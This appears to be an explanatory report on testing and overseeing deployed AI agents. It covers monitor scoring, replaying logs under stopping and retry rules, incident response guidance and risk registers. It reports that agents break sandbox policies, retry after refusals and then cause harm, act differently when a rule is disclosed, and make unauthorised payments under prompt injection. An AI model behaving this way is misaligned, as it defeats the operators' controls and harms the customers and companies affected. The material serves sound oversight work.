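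Changes to other agents matter too. In another experiment, an agent broke policy in 17.8% of runs when it started with a clean workspace, but in 11.5% when it took over from another agent. Testing the agent alone would have overstated the harm in that system, and might understate it in a different one.

A supplier may also change a model without telling anyone. To detect large changes, the retailer could run its 60 common scenarios every day for $30, or about $11,000 a year. An engineer can approve a new email signature after running these scenarios. The finance director should sign a new approval record for a new model, because it could change the losses the director accepted.

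### Replaying old runs under a new rule

Testing every proposed change from scratch is expensive, and a live trial exposes customers to the risk the company is trying to assess. *AGENT-RISK* offers a way to find out how much a company can learn from runs it has already recorded.

In the main experiments, a second model, the monitor, scores the risk of each tool call before it runs. A company might want to add a **stopping rule**, which ends the run when a score exceeds a threshold, or a **retry rule**, which refuses the risky call and lets the agent try something else. Software applies the proposed rule to each run's recorded scores until the old and new rules would first make different decisions. Each run then falls into one of three groups.

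- **Runs that act as before.** The new rule never intervenes, so the recorded result still applies.
- **Runs that stop.** The log shows what happened before the stop, and the company states in advance how it will value a stopped run.
- **Runs that continue differently.** The agent acts after a refusal that never happened in the old run. The company needs closely matching cases, a new run from that point, or an estimate of the best and worst possible results.

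Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up run of four steps. The old rule allowed every action, and the proposed rule stops the run when any score is above 0.94.

| Step | Monitor's score | Old rule | New stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Runs | Runs |
| 2 | 0.20 | Runs | Runs |
| 3 | 0.97 | Runs | Stops before the action |
| 4 | 0.30 | Runs | Never happens |

Suppose a new rule would have refused the agent's action at step 3 of a run, and the log records that the run caused harm but not when. The rule would have prevented harm at step 4 but would have acted too late to prevent harm at step 2. Collecting more runs with the same missing detail would not show which occurred. If the rule allows the agent to retry after a refusal, even a complete log cannot show what the agent would have done after being refused at step 3.

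Knowing when each harm occurred allowed the researchers to set a much tighter limit on the rate of harm. Using 300 recorded runs, they could show with 95% confidence that harm would occur in at most 6.4% of runs under a stopping rule. When they removed the timing data, the lowest limit they could establish was 15.9%.

A company planning to replay its logs should therefore record the following.

| Record | Why replay needs it | When the company can leave it out |
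|---|---|---|
| The monitor's score for each action | To find where the new rule would intervene | The monitor gives the same score when run again |
| The time of each harm | To separate harm before a stop from harm after it | A program can work it out from the tool calls |
| The cost of each step | To know what the run had cost before it stopped | Another record contains it |
| Inputs, random seeds and server settings | To run the agent again under the same conditions | The change affects only the rule |

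Retry rules also require a saved copy of the system at each point where the rule might intervene. For the refunds agent, the copy would contain the conversation, orders and payments as they stood at that moment.

### The test of two retry rules

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a coding agent that typed commands in a sandbox. They counted a run as harmful if the agent broke any of four rules, such as the ban on using the network or changing files outside its working folders. They recorded 7,200 runs without safeguards and asked whether to add either of two retry rules. The lenient rule would have intervened in 14% of the runs and the strict one in 41%.

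Under criteria set in advance, a rule could be approved only with 95% confidence that harm was at most 25% and task success was at least 37%.

| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm possible according to the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate after targeted reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision after reruns | Refuse | Approve |
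| Decision after live runs | Refuse | Approve |

The ranges from the log alone are wide because, after a refusal, an agent might give up every time or go on to cause harm every time. Both ranges include the 25% limit, so the researchers could not decide either case from the log. They then restored the sandbox at each point where a rule first intervened and ran only what came next. For the strict rule, they found harm in 1,140 of 7,200 runs, or 15.8%. This total comprises 387 runs that acted as before, 23 in which harm preceded a refusal at the last step, and 730 reruns.

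Simpler shortcuts gave wrong estimates. One treated every refusal as the end of the run and put harm under the lenient rule at 24.5%, just low enough to meet the limit. But in live runs, the agent often tried again after a refusal and caused harm.

The reruns took 31,706 calls to the agent's model, half as many as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions 90% of the time. That saving applies only if the log already exists. Recording the log took another 102,779 calls, and the live test would have needed only 47% of the combined total. The researchers calculated the size of the live test after seeing the results, so the comparison is approximate.

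Deployed agents already produce logs, which makes the method more practical. But a company that keeps only ordinary logs could not do the same reruns, because they also relied on 16,456 saved copies of the sandbox, which took up 441 gigabytes.

The retailer might use the method to test a rule that refuses any refund above the price paid and lets the agent try again. Suppose the rule changes nothing in 9,700 of 10,000 logged cases and intervenes in the other 300. If 110 of the 9,700 unchanged cases had wrong refunds, the new error rate is between 1.1% and 4.1%, depending on how many of the 300 end in a wrong refund. Rerunning the 300 with simulated customers costs $300, compared with $10,000 for a new test of 10,000 cases. If 20 of the reruns end in a wrong refund, the estimated error rate is 1.3%.

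### Assumptions and limits of replay

Replay is valid only if nothing changes except the rule. If the supplier updates the model in the same week, the old runs no longer show how the agent behaves.

Replay also assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate the new rule. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned a stopping rule in the agent's instructions, the rule stopped 181 of 400 runs, compared with 153 when they didn't mention it. Ten runs in each group caused harm, but replay had failed to predict the number of stops. The retailer should not use replay to assess a rule that it also describes to the agent.

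Replay also requires an assumption about what happens after a run is stopped. When the refunds agent stops, for example, an employee takes over and may also pay the wrong amount. In one log of 1,000 runs, replay predicted harm in 3.9% of runs, assuming no harm followed a stop. The rule would have stopped 372 runs before any harm occurred. If one in six of those later led to harm in some other way, the total would exceed 10%.

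Saved copies must also restore the real situation accurately, but the researchers checked this only for the files. In all four comparisons of retry rules, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted, so a company should leave a margin when an estimate is close to its limit.

The evidence comes mainly from a coding sandbox and two related models, neither of which was trying to evade the rules. In one sandbox log, the agent failed 87% of its tasks, so it was not ready for deployment. A smaller experiment with an airline's booking system is closer to the refunds agent. The log from that experiment and 159 reruns gave a prediction of 597 policy breaches in 1,200 runs under a retry rule, and the live test produced 598.

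Replaying old cases works best for testing stricter rules. The retailer can use it to see what would happen if it lowered the agent's refund limit from $50 to $30. Raising the limit needs new tests or another stage of supervised release, because the agent had to stop at $50 and its logs contain no larger refunds that it handled alone.

### Handling an incident

In October 2026, the US government agencies NIST, NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the civilian cyber security agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives voluntary advice on incidents involving AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for AI.

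They wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to companies deploying such agents. NSA (2026) encourages all organisations that use the technology to adopt them. A retailer with three restricted tools can adapt the five stages without copying every measure.

| Stage | Recommended practices | What the retailer could do |
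|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls and train people to respond | Agree on severity levels and rehearse disabling the refund tool at a weekend |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity and check the monitors | Trigger a harmless blocked request each day and confirm that the alert arrives |
| Respond | Preserve evidence and stop the activity | Disable the affected tool and save the traces |
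| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Repeat the direct tests of every restriction, then restart with less authority |
| Report | Inform affected parties, the government and the public | Tell affected customers and any regulator the law requires |

If money is still going out, the retailer should disable the refund tool before preserving evidence, even though the agencies list evidence first. Stopping the agent won't erase the retailer's payment records and traces, because they are stored in separate systems.

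Companies should also decide who can restart an agent. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance recommends involving executives in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. The guidance also advises against relying only on AI to monitor other AI. At the retailer, the duty manager should be able to stop the agent without permission, and the officers who signed the approval record should decide when to restart it.

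The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's policies or controls. An unauthorised payment could qualify if the agent made it by itself, but not if a prompt injection caused it, since the attacker then instructed it. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but the retailer loses the money either way and can use the same procedure for both. The agencies also want organisations to track near-misses, where an incident was foreseeable or imminent but didn't happen.

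### Updating the register after an incident

Suppose an attacker finds a message that makes the refunds agent pay excluded refunds, and starts using it on a Saturday with ten stolen cards. The payment system limits each card to $500 a day. Nobody reads the alert until Monday, so the attacker takes $5,000 a day for two days, or $10,000 in total.

The register allowed a loss of $5,000 from any one attacker and assumed somebody would notice the theft within a day. The head of fraud prevention now has to fix this by either arranging weekend cover or halving the card limit. The testers add the attacker's message and several variations of it to the scenario library, and search earlier traces for thefts that went unnoticed.

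The retailer should also update its loss estimate. One such theft in the first six months suggests two a year, or $20,000 in annual losses, but a single event is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one theft every 20 years to 11 a year, or roughly $500 to $111,000 a year. The retailer should use the whole range when deciding how much to spend on prevention. If halving the card limit costs little, the retailer doesn't need a more precise estimate to justify doing so.

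Reliability engineers call this cycle a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Pan and colleagues recommend comparing failure rates as well as incident counts before and after each repair. If thefts fell in a month when the agent handled half as many cases, the drop would not show that the repair worked.

Clustered failures can also create a false trend. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but after allowing for clustering, they could not distinguish the decline from no change. Similarly, one attacker might cause 20 wrong refunds in a weekend. The retailer should add all 20 to its losses but count them as one incident when it checks whether attacks have become less frequent.
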